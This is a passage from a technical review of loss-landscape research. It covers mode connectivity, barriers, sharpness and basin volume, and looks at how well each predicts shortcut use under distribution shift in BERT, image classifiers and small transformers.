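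Models trained on quite different data can share a basin after matching. Ainsworth and colleagues divided CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, between two networks. One network got 20 per cent of the examples from the first 50 categories and 80 per cent from the other 50, and the second network got the remaining examples. After weight matching, a mixture of the two networks had a lower loss on all 100 categories than either network, but not a higher accuracy. Removing a barrier between two models is therefore not evidence that they behave alike.

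The BERT models may be only slightly misaligned with one another, because moving the weights along a continuous symmetry leaves the loss unchanged. The gradient therefore has no component in that direction, and plain gradient descent with small steps tends to drift little along it. However, the fine-tuning program rescales the gradient separately for each weight, which makes drift more likely. A direct test would align the 100 models using all the known symmetries and check whether the two clusters remain.

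### Which feature of the line to measure

The strength of the correlation also depends on how one summarises the loss along a line. Juneja and colleagues found that barrier height accounts for about 24 per cent of the variation in HANS accuracy, while the convexity gap accounts for about 45 per cent.

A measure chosen because it best matches HANS will usually lose some of its advantage on new models. But the convexity gap did nearly as well on QQP, a separate task with separate models, so its success on MNLI is unlikely to be luck alone.

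Both measures are zero whether the loss along the line between two models is flat or dips smoothly in the middle, even though a dip means that mixing the models gives a lower loss than either has alone. Ainsworth and colleagues describe this as a shortcoming of the barrier, which can never be negative.

*BUMP* examined 50 pairs of wide ResNet-20s with matched neurons. Moving a network's weights 10 per cent of the way towards its partner's raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images by an average of 0.18 percentage points, but accuracy then fell towards the midpoint. Moving the same distance in a random direction gave no gain, and neither did moving towards a partner without matching the neurons first. The start of the line between two networks therefore carries information about how they are related, which a single maximum discards. The gains are small and were measured in ordinary accuracy,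 so they do not show that this part of the line would help predict behaviour under distribution shift.

Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, warn more generally against reading too much into the loss along a straight line. They studied the line from a network's initial weights to its trained weights, mostly for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and found that the shape of the loss along it was not a reliable guide to accuracy. Pretraining on ImageNet removed the barriers and raised test accuracy, which fits the intuition that barriers are a bad sign. But training on fewer images gave a line with no barrier and lowered accuracy.

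In one experiment, training was restarted from the weights at the top of a barrier. The new network learned faster and reached higher accuracy than one trained from random weights, and there was no barrier between its starting and final weights. High loss along a straight line between two sets of weights is therefore not necessarily an obstacle to training.

These findings don't contradict the BERT correlation. Vlaar and Frankle varied the training recipe and measured ordinary accuracy, whereas Juneja and colleagues compared finished models trained with the same recipe and measured how they handled unfamiliar sentences. But the findings do show that a barrier has no fixed meaning, so researchers have to establish what it predicts in each setting.

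### Distance between weights

The simplest alternative ignores the loss altogether. The Euclidean distance between two models is the length of the straight line between their weights:

$$\lVert\theta_A-\theta_B\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_i(\theta_{A,i}-\theta_{B,i})^2}$$

The distance between two models' weights is quick to compute and requires no examples. Yet when Juneja and colleagues grouped their MNLI and QQP models by this distance, they found an "extremely strong" clustering effect that also predicted generalisation. They suggest that basins may force models apart, and that the resulting distance may be the property most closely tied to generalisation strategy.

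They also consider a more extreme possibility, that there are no separate basins. All the models might lie around the edge of one round hill, and the loss between any two would then depend only on how far apart they are. To see this, let the edge be a circle of radius $r$ with a loss of zero, and let the loss at distance $\rho$ from the centre be

$$\mathcal{L}=h\left(1-\frac{\rho^2}{r^2}\right)$$

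so that the hill has height $h$. The midpoint of a line of length $d$ between two models on the circle satisfies $\rho^2=r^2-d^2/4$. The loss there, which is also the barrier and the convexity gap, is

$$B=\frac{h\,d^2}{4r^2}$$

If the models happened to bunch on two parts of the circle, the convexity gap would show two clusters even though there was only one hill.

Juneja and colleagues argue against this picture by comparing pairs of models from the same cluster with pairs from different clusters. They fitted a straight line relating distance to convexity gap for each kind of pair, and the slopes differed. For the same increase in the gap, distance grew more between models in the same cluster than between models in different clusters. They take this as a sign that distance alone does not explain the clusters, although they found no sharp division between the two kinds of pair.

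The argument is weak, because the round hill predicts the same pattern. Take $h=0.16$ and $r=1$, so that $B=0.04\,d^2$. Increasing the distance from 0.5 to 1 raises the gap by 0.03, from 0.01 to 0.04, while increasing it from 1.5 to 2 raises the gap by 0.07, from 0.09 to 0.16. Since models in the same cluster tend to be closer together, straight lines fitted to same-cluster and different-cluster pairs would have different slopes even if distance determined the gap exactly. A better test would compare same-cluster and different-cluster pairs at equal distances and check whether the different-cluster pairs have larger gaps.

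Evidence from image models suggests that barriers depend on more than the distance between models. Neyshabur and colleagues compared two pairs of chest X-ray models. The pairs differed only modestly in how far apart their two models were, yet only one pair had a barrier. Vlaar and Frankle found that a network trained with a high learning rate moved furthest from its initial weights, yet the loss fell steadily along the line from its initial to its final weights. The loss did not fall steadily for a network trained with a lower learning rate, which moved less. But neither study shows whether barriers between the BERT models depend on more than distance.

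The success of distance as a predictor also weakens the case that ridges steer training. Juneja and colleagues write that the loss surface clearly causes the distances and not the reverse. Gradients do come from the surface, but its slopes can send two runs apart without any ridge between them. If the features a model learns early determine both its strategy and where its weights go, distance predicts strategy only because it reflects how differently the models have learned. A forecaster could still use distance and avoid most of the computation needed to measure barriers.

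### Sharpness

Sharpness is a property of a single model, whereas barriers and distances compare two. Researchers have long suspected that flat minima generalise better. If new data shift the loss surface slightly, a model in a flat minimum should still have a low loss, but a model in a sharp one may not. Sharpness could also explain the barriers, because the loss rises quickly around a sharp minimum.

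Juneja and colleagues used a standard definition, the largest percentage rise in loss within a small box around the weights:

$$\phi(\theta)=100\cdot\frac{\max_{\delta}\mathcal{L}(\theta+\delta)-\mathcal{L}(\theta)}{1+\mathcal{L}(\theta)},\qquad |\delta_i|\le\epsilon\,(|\theta_i|+1)$$

They set $\epsilon$ to 0.00001, so a weight of 2 could move by at most 0.00003, and took 8,192 steps uphill to look for the maximum. This measure had a correlation of only 0.242 with HANS accuracy.

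Solutions that use different strategies can be equally sharp. In the earlier model with a cow's shape and a grassy background, the loss surface has the same curvature everywhere, so the solution that uses only shape is as sharp as the one that uses only background.

#### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic objection, which *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) discusses. One can often rescale a network's weights in a way that changes its sharpness but not its function. For example, the one-neuron network $f(x)=w_1w_2x$, with loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2$, computes the same function, $f(x)=x$, with weights $(1,1)$ as with $(10,\,0.1)$. Adding 0.1 to $w_2$ raises the loss to 0.01 in the first case, but to 1 in the second. The same function can thus look flat or sharp depending on the relative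 size of the weights in each layer.

Adaptive sharpness avoids this by changing each weight in proportion to its size. Increasing $w_2$ by 10 per cent raises the loss to 0.01 in both cases. The definition Juneja and colleagues used only partly accounts for a weight's size. For weights much smaller than 1, the added 1 in $|\theta_i|+1$ dominates, so all such weights can move by nearly the same amount. A defender of sharpness could therefore blame the poor result on this definition.

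Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on the same models. They picked 50 of the 100 BERT models at random and compared their adaptive sharpness with their errors on MNLI and on the three parts of HANS. They measured the relationship with Kendall's rank correlation,

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

where two models are in the same order if the sharper one also makes more errors. The correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on the lexical overlap items, where the models differ most. With $\tau=0.04$, the sharper model of a pair does worse about 52 per cent of the time, barely more than a coin toss.

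Kendall's $\tau$ gives lower values than the ordinary correlation. For normally distributed data, a correlation of 0.242 corresponds to a $\tau$ of about 0.16, and the convexity gap's 0.674 corresponds to about 0.47. With only 50 models, chance can easily shift $\tau$ by 0.2, so the two sharpness results are compatible. But on these models, adaptive sharpness clearly has a much weaker correlation than the convexity gap.

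#### When flatter models do worse

Sharper models can even make fewer errors under distribution shift. Andriushchenko and colleagues also studied 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. All but the original had been fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. The flatter models consistently made more errors on drawings, sketches and unusually difficult photographs of ImageNet categories.

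The likely reason is the learning rate. High learning rates led to flatter minima, but they also moved the models further from CLIP's original features, which were learned from a much larger dataset and worked better on unfamiliar images. Because the learning rate affected both sharpness and out-of-distribution accuracy, the correlation between them does not show that flatness itself did any harm. A common cause might also explain the link between barriers and HANS scores, but it can't be the learning rate, because the BERT runs differed only in their seed.

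Adaptive sharpness tracked ordinary test error in one narrow setting, among small ResNet image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with the same kinds of random image alterations. The relationship did not hold when Andriushchenko and colleagues compared networks trained with different alterations.

They argue that no definition of sharpness can work for every dataset, and illustrate this with a simple network that multiplies each input feature by a number $\beta_i$. With suitable scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the sizes $|\beta_i|$, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest of them. A low sum is a sign of good generalisation when only a few features matter, and a low maximum is when many do. Choosing a measure therefore requires knowing something about the true pattern in the data.

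### Basin volume

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured the size of the low-loss region around each trained model. The region includes every point that a straight line from the model can reach before the training loss passes a threshold, usually 0.1. This notion of a basin differs from the one used for the BERT clusters because it starts from a single model.

They estimated the volume by moving outwards from the model in 500 random directions and recording the distance $R$ to the edge in each. In $n$ dimensions the volume is

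$$V=V_{\text{ball}}\cdot\mathbb{E}[R^n]$$

where $V_{\text{ball}}$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over directions. With many weights, the longest distances dominate this average. For $n=1{,}000$, a direction in which the edge is 1 per cent further away counts about 21,000 times as much. The estimates are therefore rough, but the differences between models were usually large enough to rank them.

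Fan and colleagues trained networks on different fractions of datasets such as CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They measured the volume of each network's basin on the loss surface of the smallest fraction, which every network fitted well. Networks trained on more data had much smaller basins but did far better on test examples. Networks trained on the smallest fraction plus some wrongly labelled examples also generally had smaller basins, but they did badly on the test. A small basin can therefore accompany either good or poor generalisation.

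These results all concern ordinary test accuracy, so they are not evidence about distribution shift. Fan and colleagues also changed the training data from one network to the next, whereas the MNLI models were all trained on the same examples. When Fan and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and varied only the batch size, networks with larger volumes tended to have higher test accuracy. Volume might therefore still distinguish models trained on the same data, but the poor results for sharpness on HANS are a reason not to expect much from volume there.

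## Experiments with planted shortcuts

A HANS score isn't enough to determine which strategy a BERT model uses. With image models, experimenters can avoid this problem by planting a cue, an artificial feature that predicts the label, in the training images. They can then remove the cue, move it or pair it with the wrong object, and see how each change affects the model's answers.

Lubana and colleagues did this in 2023 with small image classifiers, using three sets of altered photographs:

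- In CIFAR-10 with boxes, a box of 3 × 3 pixels sits in a position that depends on the label.
- In CIFAR-100 with boxes, the colour of the box gives the first digit of the label's number and its position gives the second.
- In Dominoes, a CIFAR-10 photograph sits next to a picture from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Each category of photograph has its own category of clothing.

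The experiments also varied the share of training images with a cue. The remaining images were ordinary photographs, so a cue could be missing during training but was never misleading.

### Four versions of the test

Each trained network then faced four versions of the test images. The table shows what to expect from two extreme kinds of network:

| Test version | Network that uses only the object | Network that uses only the cue |
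|---|---|---|
| Cue present and correct | does well | does well |
| Cue removed | does well | guesses |
| Cue randomised | does well | guesses |
| Object randomised, cue still correct | guesses | does well |

A ResNet-18 trained on 2,500 ordinary CIFAR-10 images behaved almost exactly like the first kind. Its accuracy was between 47.4 and 47.5 per cent on the first three versions and 9.7 per cent on the last, about what random guessing among ten categories would give.

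The same procedure gave a less clear result on Dominoes. The network classified 48.5 per cent of the photographs correctly on their own, but only 31 per cent when they had clothing beside them, whether or not the clothing matched. Its training images had included no clothing, so the extra picture lowered accuracy without providing any information. A test of whether a network relies on a cue should therefore compare correct cues with random ones, as well as images with and without a cue.

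### Similarity as shared invariances

Lubana and colleagues use these tests to define when two models work in the same way. They treat each image as the product of a list of independent settings, such as which object it shows and where the box is. An intervention changes one setting and leaves the rest alone. A model is invariant to the intervention on setting $i$ if randomising that setting does not change its average loss:

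$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}(i\to\alpha)}(\theta)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}(i\to\alpha)$ is the dataset with setting $i$ changed to $\alpha$ in every image and the labels left as they were. Writing $\mathcal{I}(\theta)$ for the set of interventions to which a model is invariant, two models are mechanistically similar when

$$\mathcal{I}(\theta_1)=\mathcal{I}(\theta_2)$$

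Testing one setting at a time is enough, because a model that is unaffected by changing either of two settings is also unaffected by changing both. This reasoning would fail if a single intervention could change several settings at once. For example, one intervention might turn the object clockwise and another turn it back, while each also changed something that does not affect the model. Each intervention would then affect the model on its own, but the two together would not.

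With one planted cue there are two interventions, randomising the cue and randomising the object. A network that has learned anything useful can't ignore both, so it must ignore the cue, ignore the object, or ignore neither. The last group is so broad that a network that follows the cue 95 per cent of the time and one that follows it 5 per cent of the time would count as similar under the definition. This makes the definition hard to apply to the BERT clusters, which differ mainly in how often their members follow a shortcut.

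Despite its name, the definition also does not cover a network's internals, and the result of applying it depends on which changes the experimenter tries.

### Curved paths between different mechanisms

Lubana and colleagues show that a path without a barrier exists even between two networks that rely on completely different features, provided the networks have enough spare neurons. They use an earlier theorem that a network's zero-loss settings form a single connected set if each layer has at least one neuron more than the minimum needed to fit the data. The proof makes no assumption about which features the networks use, so one can use shape and the other background. But it assumes that both networks reach zero loss and that their neurons respond smoothly to their input.

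The theorem leaves open how complicated the path might be. To find out, Lubana and colleagues trained pairs of VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks, with one network in each pair trained on images with cues and the other on images without. Tests confirmed that the two networks worked differently, because randomising the cue greatly lowered the accuracy of the network trained with it but made no difference to the other.

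They then tried a straight line, a straight line after matching neurons, and a quadratic curve:

$$\gamma(t)=(1-t)^2\,\theta_1+2t(1-t)\,\theta_{12}+t^2\,\theta_2$$

Here $\theta_{12}$ is a third set of weights that bends the curve. They trained it the way Garipov and colleagues trained the bend in their paths. At the midpoint, $t=\tfrac12$, the weights are $\tfrac14\theta_1+\tfrac12\theta_{12}+\tfrac14\theta_2$.

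These curves connected the networks without a loss barrier, but straight lines did not, even after neuron matching. The results were similar for both network designs and all three datasets. Networks at different points on a curve responded differently when the cue or object was randomised, and a curve found with one version of the data did not keep the loss low on the other versions. If two networks use different mechanisms, the mechanism must change somewhere along any low-loss path between them, but the ordinary loss may not show where this happens.

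### The conjecture

From these results Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two low-loss networks can't be linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries of the design, they must be mechanistically dissimilar. The conjecture forbids only one of the four possible combinations:

| | No barrier on the line | Barrier remains after allowing for symmetries |
|---|---|---|
| Similar mechanisms | allowed | forbidden |
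| Dissimilar mechanisms | allowed | allowed |

The conjecture therefore doesn't imply that connected networks are similar. Lubana and colleagues name linear models as an exception, since any two solutions of a linear system can be mixed without raising the loss, whatever features they use. The earlier example of a cow's shape and a grassy background is one such case. Lubana and colleagues regard these exceptions as mainly theoretical, and in some captions they state without qualification that linearly connected networks are similar. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still call the claim a conjecture and warn that the absence of a barrier does not guarantee that two networks use the same mechanism.

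This distinction affects how other researchers can use the result. Cheng and Amiri (*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, 2026) studied unlearning methods, which try to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model without retraining it. They took Lubana and colleagues to have found that linearly connected models share mechanisms. Because the loss changed smoothly along the line between a model produced by one unlearning method and a retrained model, they concluded that the method works much as retraining does, but the conjecture does not support this inference.

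Cheng and Amiri found that most other methods produced models with no smooth linear connection to a retrained one, and they inferred that these methods work differently from retraining. This inference runs in the direction of the conjecture. But they interpolate directly between the models' weights, so a barrier between separately trained models might come from differences in how their neurons are ordered. Their measurements also show why a smooth path is weak evidence of similarity. Along one such path, scores for forgetting and for retained knowledge hardly changed, while a measure of privacy leakage ranged from −100 to +100.

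#### Why the conjecture is hard to refute

By contraposition, the conjecture implies that any two networks with the same invariances are linearly connected after accounting for symmetries. A single pair of such networks separated by a barrier that symmetries cannot explain would refute it.

Candidate counterexamples include standard-width ResNet-20s trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 and the almost identical training runs of Kwok and colleagues. Both keep a barrier after matching, and nobody has shown that the networks rely on different features. But a defender of the conjecture can always reply that they differ in some way nobody has tested, or that the matching method missed a better ordering. Making the conjecture testable would require fixing the list of interventions and the set of symmetries in advance.

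Lubana and colleagues matched neurons by their outputs, using one of Ainsworth and colleagues' methods, and argue that other symmetries matter little. Reordering the neurons before training reorders the solution in the same way, so both orderings are equally likely, but training reaches only a tiny fraction of the rescaled versions of a network. This argument is reasonable for image classifiers trained with SGD, but it does not cover the wider symmetries of attention, which these classifiers lack. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) derives further theoretical cases in which linear connectivity fails, and conditions under which it approximately holds.

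### What the proof covers

An appendix to the paper presents a proof for a simplified case. The network has one hidden layer of $N$ neurons, and its output is the average of theirs:

$$f(x;W)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x)$$

A neuron is on for an input when $w_j\cdot x$ is positive and off otherwise. The proof assumes both networks fit the training data perfectly. The line between them can then be free of barriers only if each neuron in one network is on for the same training inputs as its counterpart in the other.

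A two-neuron example shows why. Suppose that for some input $w_1\cdot x$ and $w_2\cdot x$ are 2 and −2 in one network, and −2 and 2 in the other. Each network outputs $(2+0)/2=1$. Averaging their weights makes both values zero, so the averaged network outputs 0. Swapping the second network's neurons before averaging makes the values agree, so the averaged network outputs 1.

The networks can use features of different complexity. A simple feature is a number that is negative for one label and positive for the other. With a more complex feature, the label alternates as the number increases, for example across five bands. Lubana and colleagues argue that networks using features of different complexity must have neurons that activate on different inputs, so reordering the neurons cannot remove the loss barrier between the networks.

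This theorem derives a barrier from different mechanisms, which is the converse of the conjecture that a barrier implies different mechanisms. To support the conjecture itself, the appendix relies on a corollary that if two networks have the same share of active neurons for each input, some reordering of their neurons will connect them.

The corollary is not true in general. Suppose there are two training inputs, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both with correct output 1. One network has neurons with weights $(2,2)$ and $(0,0)$, and the other has neurons with weights $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,2)$. Both networks output 1 for both inputs, and each has exactly half its neurons active on each input. But averaging their weights gives a network with neurons $(2,\,0.5)$ and $(-0.5,\,1)$, which outputs 0.75 for $(0,1)$. Swapping the neurons of one network before averaging only moves the error to the other input. SGD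 may never produce such a pair, so the example does not refute the conjecture, but it shows that the simplified case is not fully proved.

The experiments on this simplified network fit the conjecture better than the proof does. Lubana and colleagues trained networks with 512 hidden neurons on 50,000 artificial examples. When both a simple and a complex feature predicted the label, the network used only the simple one, and it was linearly connected to a network trained on the simple feature alone. Two networks that used the complex feature were connected after reordering their neurons. A barrier remained between a network that used the simple feature and one that used the complex feature.

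### Fine-tuning on clean images

The conjecture matters in practice because developers often try to remove a model's reliance on a shortcut by fine-tuning it on data without that shortcut. Neyshabur and colleagues had found that fine-tuned models usually stay linearly connected to their starting point. Lubana and colleagues asked whether these models also keep the starting model's mechanism.

They trained VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks on images with cues, then trained them for another 100 passes on images without cues, using different initial learning rates. Then they tested networks along the line between each original and its fine-tuned version, after matching neurons. The outcome depended on the learning rate and on how well the cue had predicted the label:

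| Conditions | Line on images with cues | Behaviour of the fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| Cue on some training images, small or medium rate | no barrier | still relies on the cue |
| Cue on some training images, large rate | barrier | ignores the cue |
| Cue on every training image, any rate | barrier | differs from the original |

When every training image has a cue, the original network learns nothing about the objects. It therefore has no mechanism that works on images without cues, and has to learn a new one even at a small learning rate.

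Lubana and colleagues ran a related test with only 2,500 clean images, as a baseline for their own fine-tuning method. The table shows the percentage accuracy of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with boxes, averaged over three seeds. The small learning rate was 0.001 and the medium one 0.01.

| Training images with a cue | Learning rate | Cue removed | Cue present | Cue randomised | Object randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
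| 60% | small | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| 60% | medium | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| 90% | small | 64.7 | 97.9 | 15.3 | 90.7 |
| 90% | medium | 67.2 | 95.4 | 49.6 | 46.6 |

The network in the first row has learned to recognise objects, since it classifies 75.8 per cent of clean images correctly. But its accuracy is only 17.5 per cent when the box is in a random place, because it follows the box when there is one and otherwise uses the object. A developer who tested it only on clean images would find a reasonably good classifier and no sign of the shortcut. The network in the last row falls between the two extremes, so a yes-or-no definition of invariance can't describe it well.

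#### Why the cue survives

The network's continued reliance on the box can be explained without a barrier. The clean images contain no boxes, so fine-tuning on them never penalises relying on one. The rule "follow the box if there is one, otherwise look at the object" fits the clean images and the original training images equally well, so there is little reason for fine-tuning to change it.

The learning rate further complicates the comparison, because it may affect the barrier and the behaviour separately. With a small rate, the network moves a short distance from its starting weights. Networks that are close together tend to behave alike and to have no barrier between them, and Yao and colleagues point out that shared early training is one of the two settings in which researchers usually see linear connectivity. A large rate moves the network further and destroys more of what it had learned.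 The experiment therefore shows that barriers and changes of mechanism tend to occur together, as one would expect from the conjecture, but not that crossing a barrier changed the mechanism.

Lubana and colleagues conclude from this that developers should make sure a model learns suitable mechanisms during pretraining, because ordinary fine-tuning may not replace bad ones. Fine-tuning with a large learning rate can replace them, but it loses much of the benefit of pretraining. With only 2,500 clean images, large rates often gave such poor accuracy that Lubana and colleagues left the results out of their table.

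### How planted cues differ from natural shortcuts

Planted cues are much easier to learn than most natural shortcuts. A box in a fixed position, for example, takes very little processing to detect. Lubana and colleagues chose easily detected cues so that networks would rely on them rather than on the objects. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that SGD has this bias in one simple setting, where the true label depends on a combination of two features and the shortcut is a single feature correlated with the label.

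The share of training images with the cue also matters. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut becomes easier to learn as its correlation with the label grows. A natural shortcut such as lexical overlap is harder to detect than a box and is sometimes wrong in training, so networks may adopt it less completely. The clear separation between networks that use the cue and networks that use the object could partly result from the choice of planted cues.

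When a shortcut is sometimes wrong, a model has to weigh one unreliable feature against another, which the box experiments don't test. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) analyses this problem for a classifier with two inputs, a stable feature and a shortcut, each of which is either $+1$ or $-1$. The stable feature agrees with the label with probability $(1+\gamma)/2$ in both training and testing. The shortcut agrees with probability $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ can change between training and testing.

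If the stable feature is always right, the trained classifier gives the shortcut some weight but never enough to cause a mistake. If the stable feature is sometimes wrong, the classifier switches completely to the shortcut once $\rho$ in training exceeds $\gamma$. In one of Li's examples, the stable feature is right 77.5 per cent of the time and the shortcut 90 per cent in training, so the classifier follows the shortcut. Its accuracy falls to 35 per cent on new data where the shortcut is right only that often, but where the shortcut is right 85 per cent of the time, the classifier does better than it would have with the stable feature.

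A model that relies on a shortcut therefore won't necessarily fail under distribution shift. A barrier might indicate that two models use different features, but which one fails also depends on the new data. Li's classifier depends only on how reliable each feature is, because both are equally easy to read. In the box experiments, every training image contained the object and as few as 60 per cent contained the box, yet the networks still classified by the box when it was present. For deep networks, how easy a feature is to learn clearly matters too.

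The networks and photographs were also small, and all the cues were artificial. In 2023 Lubana and colleagues proposed using image generators to repeat the tests with more natural changes, such as altering the background of a real photograph.

The biggest difference from the BERT study is that Lubana and colleagues created different mechanisms by changing the training data, either from the start or in fine-tuning, whereas the BERT models for MNLI differed only in their seed. Their results are good evidence that the data determined which feature each network used, but they don't show whether chance alone can lead networks trained on the same data into basins with different strategies. Lubana and colleagues treat the BERT results as support for their conjecture in another medium. But their argument suggests that networks trained on the same data should rarely end up with different strategies,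 since they expect such networks to share a preference for the simplest feature.

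## Repeated training runs in other tasks and models

The clusters of BERT models come from one pretrained network and three classification tasks. If basins predict behaviour more generally, other sets of near-identical training runs should also have barriers between some runs, the barriers should divide the runs into groups, and the groups should behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Most of the relevant studies measured only one or two of these.

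### RoBERTa

The first exception is in the BERT study itself. Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa, which has nearly the same design as BERT but was pretrained for longer on more text. The barriers between RoBERTa models were about as high as those between BERT models, but the RoBERTa models did not form clear clusters, and they did better on HANS than the BERT models.

A barrier between two RoBERTa models is therefore weak evidence of which one follows a shortcut. This may be because better pretraining makes grammar easy to use, so nearly every run learns to use it. If so, the barriers must come from something other than the choice between grammar and word overlap, such as a difference that HANS doesn't test or a difference in how the models encode the same strategy. The BERT pattern may be fragile, since it doesn't hold even in a model as similar as RoBERTa.

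### Averaging the weights of many models

Shared basins also matter for model soups, which are made by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models. A soup is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than one of those models, whereas an ensemble runs all of them on every input.

If the models lie in one $\epsilon$-convex basin, the soup's loss can exceed the members' average loss by at most $\epsilon$, and it may be much lower. For example, if the loss is $x^2$ and two models are at $-1$ and $1$, each has a loss of 1, but their soup is at 0 and has a loss of 0. If there is a ridge between the models, the soup may land on it, and the guarantee no longer holds.

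Wortsman and colleagues developed the method in *Model soups* (2022). Juneja and colleagues write that Wortsman's team found it worked well for image classifiers but less well for text classifiers, and suggest that the text soups may have landed on barriers between basins.

The MNLI clusters give a rough estimate of how often this could happen. If each new run has an 88 per cent chance of joining the larger cluster, five runs will all land in the same cluster with probability $0.88^5+0.12^5$, or about 53 per cent. For ten runs the figure is about 28 per cent, so most soups of ten would mix the clusters. However, a soup with nine members from one cluster and one from the other lies close to the average of the nine, where the loss may still be low. Comparing soups from a single cluster with soups that mix the two would test the explanation directly.

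More recent evidence shows that soups of text classifiers need not fail. Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, studied Laya, a model with 421 million weights that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Most of Laya is ModernBERT-large, a newer relative of BERT. They fine-tuned it with four seeds on the same 2,818 examples and averaged the weights of the resulting models in every possible combination. The soup of all four was 0.3 percentage points more accurate than its members were on average, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.6 to +1.3, so averaging had no clear effect on accuracy.

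### One word-order rule or another

Models can also differ in how they turn a statement into a question. For the statement "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a hierarchical rule moves the main verb phrase's auxiliary, giving "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A linear rule moves the first auxiliary, giving "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers on this task from random weights. Every training question was ambiguous. For example, both rules move the same word in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". The two rules gave different answers on the out-of-distribution questions, so a model that always used the hierarchical rule would score 100 per cent and one that always used the linear rule would score 0.

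The models also had to copy some statements unchanged, and Qin and colleagues used these statements to influence which rule a model learned. Some had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the unicorn example, while others had the extra clause at the end. Models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule when every statement had the clause in the middle, but none of the 50 seeds learned it when no statement did. All the models reached 100 per cent on in-distribution questions.

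#### Runs that settle and runs that don't

Qin and colleagues then trained 50 seeds on each of five mixtures of the two kinds of statement. They saved each model every 2,000 steps during a run of 300,000 steps, and measured how much its out-of-distribution accuracy moved between one checkpoint and the next:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\big|\mathrm{Acc}_t-\mathrm{Acc}_{t-1}\big|$$

Here $T$ is the set of checkpoints and TV is total variation. A model that climbs steadily from 0 to 100 per cent over 150 checkpoints has a TV of about 0.007, while one that swings between 20 and 80 per cent at every checkpoint has a TV of 0.6.

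Every stable run ended near 100 per cent or near 0, whatever the mixture. For some mixtures, such as one in which 10 per cent of the statements favoured the linear rule, some stable runs ended near 100 per cent and others near 0. Different seeds can therefore lead to different rules even with the same training data. This is a clearer example than the BERT models, which differed mainly in how often they followed a shortcut.

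In other runs, out-of-distribution accuracy rose and fell throughout training, while training loss and in-distribution accuracy stayed steady. Many of these unstable runs ended with intermediate scores, and the final scores are clearly bimodal (grouped around two separate values) only when the unstable runs are left out.

The variety of the statements mattered too. Qin and colleagues kept 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements with a clause in the middle, but changed how many distinct grammatical structures the statements contained:

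| Distinct structures | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable training, but no general rule |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable training, with different results across seeds |
| 50 or more | Stable training and the hierarchical rule |

Models in the first group applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen but not to new ones. A run can therefore be stable without having learned either of the two general rules.

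#### What oscillation implies for trapping

These results are based on accuracy during training, not on loss barriers between the finished models. The stable runs might lie in two basins, but their accuracy alone isn't enough to show that. Because the networks started from different random weights, anyone measuring barriers between them would first need to match their neurons.

The unstable runs are hard to reconcile with the idea that basins trap a model in one strategy. If a ridge in the ordinary loss kept a run on one side, the model should not be able to switch back and forth between mostly hierarchical and mostly linear answers while its training loss stayed steady. It may be following a curved path of low loss around the ridge, or there may be no ridge. Qin and colleagues also cite Ahuja and colleagues (2024), who found that both rules can coexist in one network. If so, a small change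 in the weights might be enough to change which rule the model mostly follows.

Trapping could still occur in the stable runs, but a run may also keep a rule because its training data reinforces it at every step. A useful test would measure the loss along a straight line between the weights of two checkpoints from one unstable run, one with a high out-of-distribution score and one with a low score. Checkpoints from a single run share most of their training history, so differently ordered neurons would be less of a problem. If the loss stayed flat along this line, that would show that the rule can change without crossing a barrier.

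### Scores that form two groups

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) looked for bimodal scores in other tasks. They trained hundreds of small transformers on addition examples of up to length 35 and tested them at length 40. Many networks did well and many did badly, with fewer in between. A counting task gave a similar result, and Zhao and colleagues report the same pattern for grammatical generalisation.

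The split depended on the size of the network. Networks with one layer never learned to add longer numbers, even when they were perfect on the lengths seen in training. Successful runs first appeared at three layers when Zhao and colleagues varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. Above those sizes, the share of successful runs generally rose with size.

This can make steady progress look sudden. If $p$ is the share of runs that succeed, the average score across seeds is

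$$\bar s=p\,s_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,s_{\text{failure}}$$

Suppose successful runs score 80 per cent and failed runs 5 per cent. When the probability of success $p$ rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the average score rises from 35 to 50 per cent, but the most common score jumps from 5 to 80 per cent. A laboratory that trains only one model of each size may see no improvement or a very large one, depending on the seed.

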